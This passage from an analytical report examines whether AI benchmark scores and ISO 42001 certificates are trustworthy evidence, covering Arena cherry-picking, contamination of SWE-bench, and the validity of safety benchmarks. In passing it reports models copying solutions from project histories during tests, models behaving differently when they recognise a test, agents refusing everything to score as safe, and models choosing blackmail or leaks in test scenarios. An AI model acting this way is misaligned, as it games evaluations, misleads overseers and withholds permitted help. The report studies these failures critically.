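where N is the number of versions, σₜᵣᵤₑ is the standard deviation of their true scores and σₙₒᵢₛₑ is the typical error in a measured score. After 3,000 votes the error is about 6.3 points.

If a developer submits 50 identical versions, the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, all of it luck. That formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain; an exact calculation gives about 14 points. If the versions' true scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the exact calculation puts the best of the 50 about 47 points above the average version. About 4 of those points are luck. The other 43 reflect a real preference among Arena visitors and wouldn't disappear if more people voted.

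The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how much the versions differ, which outsiders don't know. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten versions in a summary of the findings, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The standard deviation of the versions' scores would have to be about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

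LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the spread in the researchers' simulation was arbitrary. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink to zero as new visitors voted. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, clarifies that this estimate covers only luck. The note treats real differences between versions as harmless, arguing that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

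The two sides largely agree about luck, since 11 points is close to what Singh and colleagues' method gives for identical versions. They disagree about whether the rest of the gain is a distortion. The version that wins the most votes is also the developer's best model if Arena visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users, but it may not be if visitors prefer longer or more flattering answers than those users would.

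Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from noise. The 38-point difference between the larger model's versions suggests that different versions can score noticeably differently, although one pair is weak evidence of how much they usually differ.

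The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena was customized to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, added the publicly downloadable version, and promised to tighten its policies. Someone who had chosen Llama 4 because of its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked.

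A developer can also train a model on the kind of requests that Arena visitors make. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different proportions of Arena data. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

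LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that the same training would double a model's success on the Arena itself. The MMLU result is also limited, because training on real conversations might make a model more useful in conversation without teaching it any facts. A better comparison would use a new group of people with different requests.

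LMArena also denied favouritism, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. New votes remove the luck from a score, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the version that Arena visitors like most. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first replies had not addressed this cherry-picking. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three.

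If a developer published every score, it could still choose its best version, but observers could take that choice into account. A score of 1,300 from a developer's only attempt is better evidence of capability than the same score from the best of 27.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination can happen even if the developer didn't intend to cheat, because training data often includes text from the internet, where the benchmark's questions and answers may be posted. The model may then answer correctly from memory but fail on a similar question it hasn't seen.

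Researchers can check for contamination directly by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. Contamination might explain the 10-point drop, but the new questions might also be harder. To estimate the effect of difficulty, researchers can test an older model trained before either set existed. If that model gets 50% on the old questions and 45% on the new ones, difficulty probably accounts for about 5 points of the drop and contamination for the rest.

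Even this comparison needs a lot of questions. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of the 5-point estimate is about 4 points if the errors in the four scores are independent, so chance could easily explain the result. With 5,000, it is about 1.3 points. The comparison also assumes that the change in difficulty shifts the scores of strong and weak models by the same number of points, which may not be true.

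Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions so that contamination has less time to build up. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent sources. However, scores from different months are hard to compare unless the questions are equally difficult.

When researchers have no equivalent new questions, they can test whether a model remembers the old ones. A model that can recite an answer has almost certainly seen it. This method can detect contamination but can't measure how many points the contamination added, because the model might have solved some of the remembered problems anyway. Failure to recite an answer doesn't prove that the test is clean either, since a model may do better on a question it has seen even if it can't quote the answer. OpenAI used this method in 2026 on what had become a standard programming test.

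### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. It passes if its code satisfies tests it hasn't seen. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

The original SWE-bench set contained many unfair problems. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) describes how OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500. Developers soon began to report scores on the new set as standard when they released a model. OpenAI also used this kind of test to assess risk, because its safety policy covers the ability to do software work without supervision. An unreliable score could therefore mislead a safety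 team as well as a customer.

About 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it and was asking other developers to do the same. In the six months before that, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

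OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description didn't mention.

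Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was already within three points of that limit. The slowdown was therefore partly a result of the limit, and it gave little information about whether models were still improving at programming.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve fairly. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project had introduced it, which suggests that its training data covered later versions of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, as much as the improvement in the top score over the previous six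 months. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much contamination raised GPT-5.2's score.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it had memorized. Another model checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much. Each tested model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description word for word on some problems. When given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the fix with the exact line numbers.

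These results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. If contamination added 5 points to every leading model's score, customers would overestimate all of the models, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking becomes misleading when some models have seen more of the answers than others.

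OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it tested, so outside opinions are useful. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself.

### The replacements

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But scores on this test also climbed quickly, with the best result on its 731 public problems rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

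Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated review followed by closer checks found that 200 of the 731 problems were broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. Many of the broken problems had the same faults as problems in the previous benchmark, but some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

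The top score implies that some broken problems can be passed. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 problems, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in about 69 problems, so at least 36 of those passes were on problems whose main fault was something else. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code or known the original fix.

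A model may also have looked the answer up during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software projects' version histories. This differs from the usual contamination, in which the model has seen the answer in training. New questions wouldn't prevent it if the model could still find their answers during the test.

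One of the newer tests, FrontierCode, comes from Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says the test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's work. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the problems, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes an updated version, says grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist. The checklist includes whether the new code breaks anything and whether it follows the project's conventions.

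A model that has learned to pass automated tests with messy code should therefore do worse on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Verified. Writing the problems specifically for the benchmark should also reduce the mismatch between descriptions and tests that OpenAI found in the older sets. However, the checklist adds more human judgment, and two good maintainers may disagree about whether to accept the same work.

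Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on the benchmark, the best result in the comparison published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best reported score | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing hidden tests | 80.9% by February 2026 | Faulty tests, contamination |
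| SWE-Bench Pro | Passing hidden tests on longer problems | 80.3% when OpenAI reviewed it in 2026 | About 30% of problems broken, copied solutions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Work that a maintainer would accept | 49.1% in November 2026 | Depends partly on maintainers' judgment |

The scores in the table measure different things, so the lower figure for FrontierCode doesn't mean that models have become worse. It does leave more room for better models to stand out, though that may not last long. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in less than a year.

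### Is this a fashion cycle?

The succession of programming tests resembles Pesendorfer's fashion cycle, in which a new design replaces one that too many people own. Once several companies have models that score about 80%, a developer that wants to stand out needs another test. Organisations that create tests may gain attention by launching new ones, and a company that sells AI tools may prefer a test that measures what its products do well.

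But the causes differ. In Pesendorfer's model, the designer debases the old design by cutting its price, and the people who buy it later are no richer than before. A benchmark can stop distinguishing the leading models because they have improved, even if its creator changes nothing and nobody cheats. Fashion buyers also pay for each new design and get nothing from it except a way to find one another, whereas a harder test can reveal weaknesses that developers then fix.

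The programming tests don't fit either explanation perfectly. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of faulty problems and leaked answers, not because models had mastered the work. But models were also improving. If they had only been remembering old answers, they should have improved little on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found much less contamination. Their rapid gains there are better evidence of progress than the last few points on the older test, though copied solutions and broken problems make it hard to know how much of the 57-point rise is real.

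An old benchmark also keeps some of its value, unlike an old fashion in Pesendorfer's model. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified no longer sets a model apart from its strongest rivals, but a new model that scored only 40% would very probably be a worse programmer than those rivals. A high score, like a smartphone in 2026, is now weak evidence of high rank, but its absence is still strong evidence of low rank.

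## Safety benchmark scores

Safety benchmarks test how a model behaves when it could do harm. They may count how often it helps with a crime, repeats a stereotype or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. People also use the scores to judge developers. Experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 considered benchmark results among other evidence, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. But it isn't obvious that a good safety score ever distinguished careful developers from careless ones, and if it didn't, it had no value as evidence of care to lose.

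A score can be poor evidence of care because the test is invalid, unreliable or debased. An *invalid* test measures the wrong thing. If a test of truthfulness really measures general knowledge, a careless developer with a knowledgeable model will pass it, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 from the start. An *unreliable* test's results depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as which AI model marks the answers. Some careful developers then fail by chance and some careless ones pass, which also moves the ratio towards 1. A *debased* test once separated careful developers from careless ones but no longer does, because careless developers have found a way to score well, for example by training on the published questions.

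Signal debasement covers the debased test but not the test that measures the wrong thing. The two need different fixes, because keeping the questions secret can prevent copying but can't make a test measure the right thing.

### Safety or capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

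They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. To calculate it, they put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single combination captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

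For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low. The table shows some of their results, with all tests scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
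| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to trick the model | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help to make biological weapons | −0.88 |

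Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks mostly were not.

The choice of formula can be enough to turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, and lower is better:

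Brier score = calibration error + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This simple version assumes that a model is equally confident about every answer. A model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time with only 70% confidence has a calibration error of 0.2², or 0.04, and a Brier score of 0.13. The second model gets the better (lower) Brier score even though only the first model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across real language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

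A strong negative correlation also links a safety score to capability. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP open to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve its score by making a model more capable. But WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so the models that look safest are mostly the least capable ones, and a good score is little evidence that a developer took care over safety.

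A high positive correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid, however. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even on a perfect test. Some kinds of safety may also depend on capability, since a model that understands its instructions should cause fewer accidents. The correlation shows only that a developer might have raised its score without taking extra care.

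In later studies, how closely safety scores tracked capability depended on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety measure and models' Chatbot Arena scores. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones and found that one safety measure had a correlation of 0.91 with capability and another had 0.24. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety improved with model size, but more slowly above about 4 billion parameters. It also found that different ways of retraining the same model had very different effects on its safety.

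### A high score for always saying "unsafe"

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

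F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came close to this strategy. It recognized only 4% of the safe records as safe, and its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702 even though it recognized 97% of the safe records. A customer comparing the official scores would think the two models were equally good at the task.

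Llama-3.1-8B also had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. A failed attempt counts as safe on AgentHarm. The model may have been unable to finish some of the tasks, since it had the second-lowest score of the 18 on a test of science knowledge.

An agent that refuses every request can also look safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 agent benchmarks and found that 24 measured safety without checking whether the agent was still useful. Scores on these tests can mislead even if nobody cheats, so the tests are invalid as overall measures of safety rather than debased.

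### Do scores separate developers?

Wang and colleagues also examined whether models from different developers differ in safety after controlling for capability. They ran two safety tests on an expanded set of about 40 models. One put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the other used jailbreaks. After they adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in rank on the first safety test and 57% on the second.

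The models o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively. This is the best evidence here that safety scores can provide information about developers that capability scores don't. But the data cover only 33 models by seven developers, and knowledge tests may miss skills an agent needs.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) also put models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in its top tier. The best and worst models were 34 points apart on average, but with only ten evaluations per model, no model was significantly better or worse than the others after a correction for multiple comparisons.

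Developers' models can score differently even if the developers are equally careful. A model doesn't learn to resist jailbreaks just by becoming more knowledgeable, so a good result is some evidence that its developer worked on the problem, but the developer might still be careless about risks that the test doesn't cover. These studies include no separate evidence of how careful each developer was, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

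A test that separates developers can still be too easy. With one well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the scores were saturated. Wang and colleagues had to average results from three prompts to tell the best models apart.

### What should a safety test measure?

Predicting harm requires knowing how severe a model's bad answers are, as well as how many there are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that their creators had defined in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude answer and a dangerous one as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for their levels.

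Among other changes, Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting failure rates for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Yu and colleagues use an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, as an example. It refused 84.8% of test requests for sexual content and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism, so it did better on sexual content by refusal rate. But in a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of requests, and violence and extremism made up 0.79%. Their formula gives about 9,000 answered requests for sexual content per million requests, compared with about 1,500 for violence and extremism. Their published figures for these two categories don't follow from the formula and put them in the opposite order.

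This adjustment helps estimate harm to the public, but it can make a score weaker evidence of a developer's care. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator might reasonably look at the more popular product first, but its popularity doesn't show that OpenAI was less careful.

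A model's answers in a test may also differ from its actions as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent has to pick out the important facts from emails, files and chat messages, and can take many actions that no questionnaire lists. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear how well questionnaire answers predict agents' behaviour. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

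### The same answers, marked by different scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much a safety score depends on the method behind it. They chose five benchmarks that base their categories of harm on AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, for 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers marked the same answer, so differences between scorers couldn't come from changes in the model's behaviour.

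The table shows how the five scorers marked the answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | What it looks for | Answers it called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance against policy | about 29% |
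| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points versus 9.9. However, scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Their design also can't separate the effects of the AI judge, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe".

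A stricter scorer can change how models rank, rather than lowering every score equally, because models fail in different ways. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, model A refuses 70 and gives detailed instructions for 30. Model B refuses 20, discusses 70 in general terms and gives detailed instructions for 10. A scorer that counts any discussion of a harmful topic as unsafe would rate 30% of A's answers and 80% of B's unsafe. A scorer that counts only harmful details would rate 30% of A's and 10% of B's unsafe, and so rank B as safer.

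Something like this seems to have happened to WiroAI-Finance, a model its developers had adapted for financial work. Its rank among the 13 models in the experiment varied by nine positions, even though Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it called almost everything unsafe. So at least one combination put it among the five safest models, and at least one other put it among the five least safe. A bank that wanted a model from the safer half could have accepted or rejected it depending on which benchmark it read.

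Rankings at the extremes were much more stable. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. Safety benchmarks can therefore identify a model with no safeguards, but they are less dependable for choosing between mid-ranked models, where a customer is more likely to need help.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking was more similar to its own rankings for other harms, with a correlation of 0.69, than to other benchmarks' privacy rankings.

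Question format also affects safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on a test of bias and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. Part of the increase may come from the marking, because an AI judge scored the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones.

Gringras also estimated the dependability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as showing that safety results hardly generalize from one benchmark to another, but that claim is too strong for such a wide interval. Gringras's result is still a good reason not to approve or reject a model based on one combined score.

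Safety benchmarks produce different rankings of models because they define and mark safety in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that when they split a benchmark's questions in half at random, the two halves ranked models almost identically, so adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove the differences between benchmarks.

### Who uses the scores, and who copies them?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The developers said benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help hold companies accountable. But they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. Those in industry based their safety decisions on user logs, feedback and attempts to break the model, not on published benchmarks. One said companies often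 develop and publicize safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign".

If that is typical, published scores serve more as signals to outsiders than as a way to make models safer. But a sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how typical it is.

The developers also worried about copying. One argued that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and so gave each dataset an expected expiry date and regularly updated the benchmark. The other four hadn't updated theirs and had no plans to, citing the cost and lack of reward. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks they reviewed also used fixed data.

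MLCommons, a consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, tries to prevent copying by publishing 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeping another 12,000 private for the official test. Researchers could compare scores on the two sets, as they do with old and new questions on capability benchmarks. If models scored better on the practice prompts and the gap grew over the years, mainly among developers whose safeguards failed in other ways, that would be strong evidence that the score was being debased.

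None of the studies above made that comparison. The developers' worries are plausible, given what happened to programming benchmarks, but they aren't measurements. The evidence that many safety tests were invalid or unreliable to begin with is much stronger than the evidence that copying has ruined good ones.

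## ISO 42001 and other compliance certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, the main certificate that AI companies display, covers how a company manages its AI work. Unlike a safety benchmark score, it can be awarded without anyone testing a model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a bank with a chatbot can hold the same certificate as the company that trained the model behind it.

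### What the standard requires

ISO (2023) requires a company to set up an *AI management system*, a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for carrying it out. The company must identify the risks of its AI systems, judge how likely and serious they are, choose measures to reduce them, and get a manager to accept whatever risk remains. It must also assess how its systems could affect people and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Later clauses cover monitoring, internal audits and the correction of failures.

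The company itself chooses which of its activities the management system covers and sets the criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk, but the company can exclude any it considers unnecessary if it explains why in a *statement of applicability*.

Suppose two developers each find that their chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 5 of every 1,000 test conversations. One has set its limit at 1 in 1,000 and delays the release, while the other has set its limit at 10 and goes ahead. Both could pass an ISO 42001 audit if they followed their own procedures and recorded their decisions. An auditor might question a reckless limit, but the standard doesn't specify a maximum rate.

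The certificate is therefore evidence about a management process, not about the safety of a model. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. It also doesn't replace legal requirements. In July 2026 European standards bodies published a separate standard for providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act.

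### Who audits the company, and who checks the auditor

Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits, and like TRUSTe they are paid by the companies they certify. DQS, one of these bodies, describes a two-stage audit. Auditors usually begin with the company's documents and then look for evidence that its staff follow them. According to TrustAtlas' *ISO 42001*, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

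One example is the certificate published by Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company. The auditors last visited on 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due within a year. The certificate covers Auditdata's use of AI to support software development, provide consulting services and run its internal processes. It doesn't mention AI features in the products Auditdata sells, and it expressly doesn't authorise the company to label products with it.

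National accreditation bodies accredit certifiers that they judge competent to audit against a particular standard. These bodies include UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) links 99 of them.

Companies could buy ISO 42001 certificates before specific rules for the auditors were published. According to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), ANAB accredited its first ISO 42001 certifier, Schellman, in September 2024, and RvA accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) that December. ISO and IEC didn't publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what these certifiers must be able to do, until July 2025, about 19 months after ISO 42001 itself. Until then, accreditation bodies had to rely on more general requirements. Tesseract Academy sells checks on certification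 claims, so it gains if buyers distrust certificates, but it doesn't argue that the early ones were worthless.

The new rules mostly concern independence and competence. A final draft from ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising the companies they certify on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers can't carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name. They need staff who understand AI and the client's industry, and insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. The draft also sets how long an audit should take, based partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. In its description of the published version, ISO (2025) promises more consistent and credible audits.

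In Spence's model, a longer audit by people who understand AI should make a certificate harder to get, especially for a careless company, which has more to fix or hide. Nobody has measured whether this has happened. The rules also don't change who pays the certifier.

### How "first" became common

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024 and describes itself as the first major cloud provider to do so. Anthropic followed in January 2025. Both certificates predate ISO 42006. By the second half of 2026, CEPA had listed AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

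As more organisations earned the certificate, their claims to be first became narrower. KPMG (2025) announced that KPMG International was the first international entity among the Big Four accounting firms to hold it, and mentioned that KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already did. Explore Agentic, an online glossary, lists KPMG Australia as the first organisation to hold it and reports that Boston Consulting Group announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred. Certifiers make similar claims, and BSI (2026) announced that it was the first to be accredited by all three of ANAB, UKAS and RvA.

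| Announcement | Organisation | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AWS | First major cloud provider |
| December 2025 | KPMG International | First international entity of a Big Four firm |
| January 2026 | BCG | Among the first hundred holders |
| March 2026 | BSI | First certifier with all three accreditations |

Only one company can be the first to get a certificate, so later ones can claim to be first only within a smaller group. The announcements don't show that the certificate has been debased, since more companies may have built a sound management process.

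Having a certificate doesn't help a customer choose among the six companies on CEPA's list, because they all have one. Differences in scope may still help. AWS's 2024 certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. According to Explore Agentic, IBM's covers its Granite models. A customer who wanted a different AI service from either company would have learned little about it from the certificate.

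Nobody has an official count of ISO 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces ISO's figures for 16 standards, from 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, to 26 for the least common, but ISO 42001 isn't among them. The global database IAF CertSearch can't provide a count either. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* confirms that certifiers in Germany don't have to use it, and Tesseract Academy found that users can't list the certificates a given certifier has issued. Unofficial lists miss important holders. Explore Agentic could verify only ten holders in April 2026 and left out Anthropic, which had been certified for more than a year.

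BCG's claim suggests that only around a hundred ISO 42001 certificates existed when BCG qualified. By comparison, in 2024 companies held 96,709 certificates for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. An ISO 42001 certificate can therefore be rare among businesses but nearly universal among the largest AI suppliers. Having one may still help a small software company stand out, but it doesn't distinguish OpenAI from other large suppliers.

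### Are certified companies safer?

Nobody appears to have published data comparing the safety of certified and uncertified AI companies, so nobody can calculate the certificate's likelihood ratio. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks. That benefit is plausible, but this is the company's description of its own work and doesn't measure harm.

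Evidence about other standards is hard to apply to ISO 42001. According to FictionTalk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), a repost of an ISO press release, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 improves companies' environmental performance. ISO sells that standard, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that volunteer for certification may also have already been cleaner than others, and pollution is easier to measure than the risk of a rare AI accident.

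Data from breached organisations alone also can't establish whether complying with a security standard helps protect against breaches. Verizon, which investigates payment-card data breaches, reported in 2018 that none of the breached organisations it had examined since 2010 fully complied with the card industry's security standard at the time of the breach. If most organisations that avoided breaches did comply, the figure is evidence that compliance protects them, but if hardly any did, it is mainly evidence that companies let their standards slip between audits.

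A better test of ISO 42001 would follow similar companies that were certified at different times, and check whether each had fewer incidents or better safety results after its audit than companies still waiting for theirs. This would be difficult with the leading developers, because there are few of them and their models changed a lot over the same period. Smaller companies that build products on other developers' models would give researchers a much larger sample.

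### Reading a narrow certificate broadly

In 2026 an Australian security practitioner proposed the term *scope laundering* for presenting or reading a claim that is true within its scope as if it covered everything the reader cares about. This can happen without anyone lying, and it differs from counterfeiting because the certificate is genuine and the company met its conditions.

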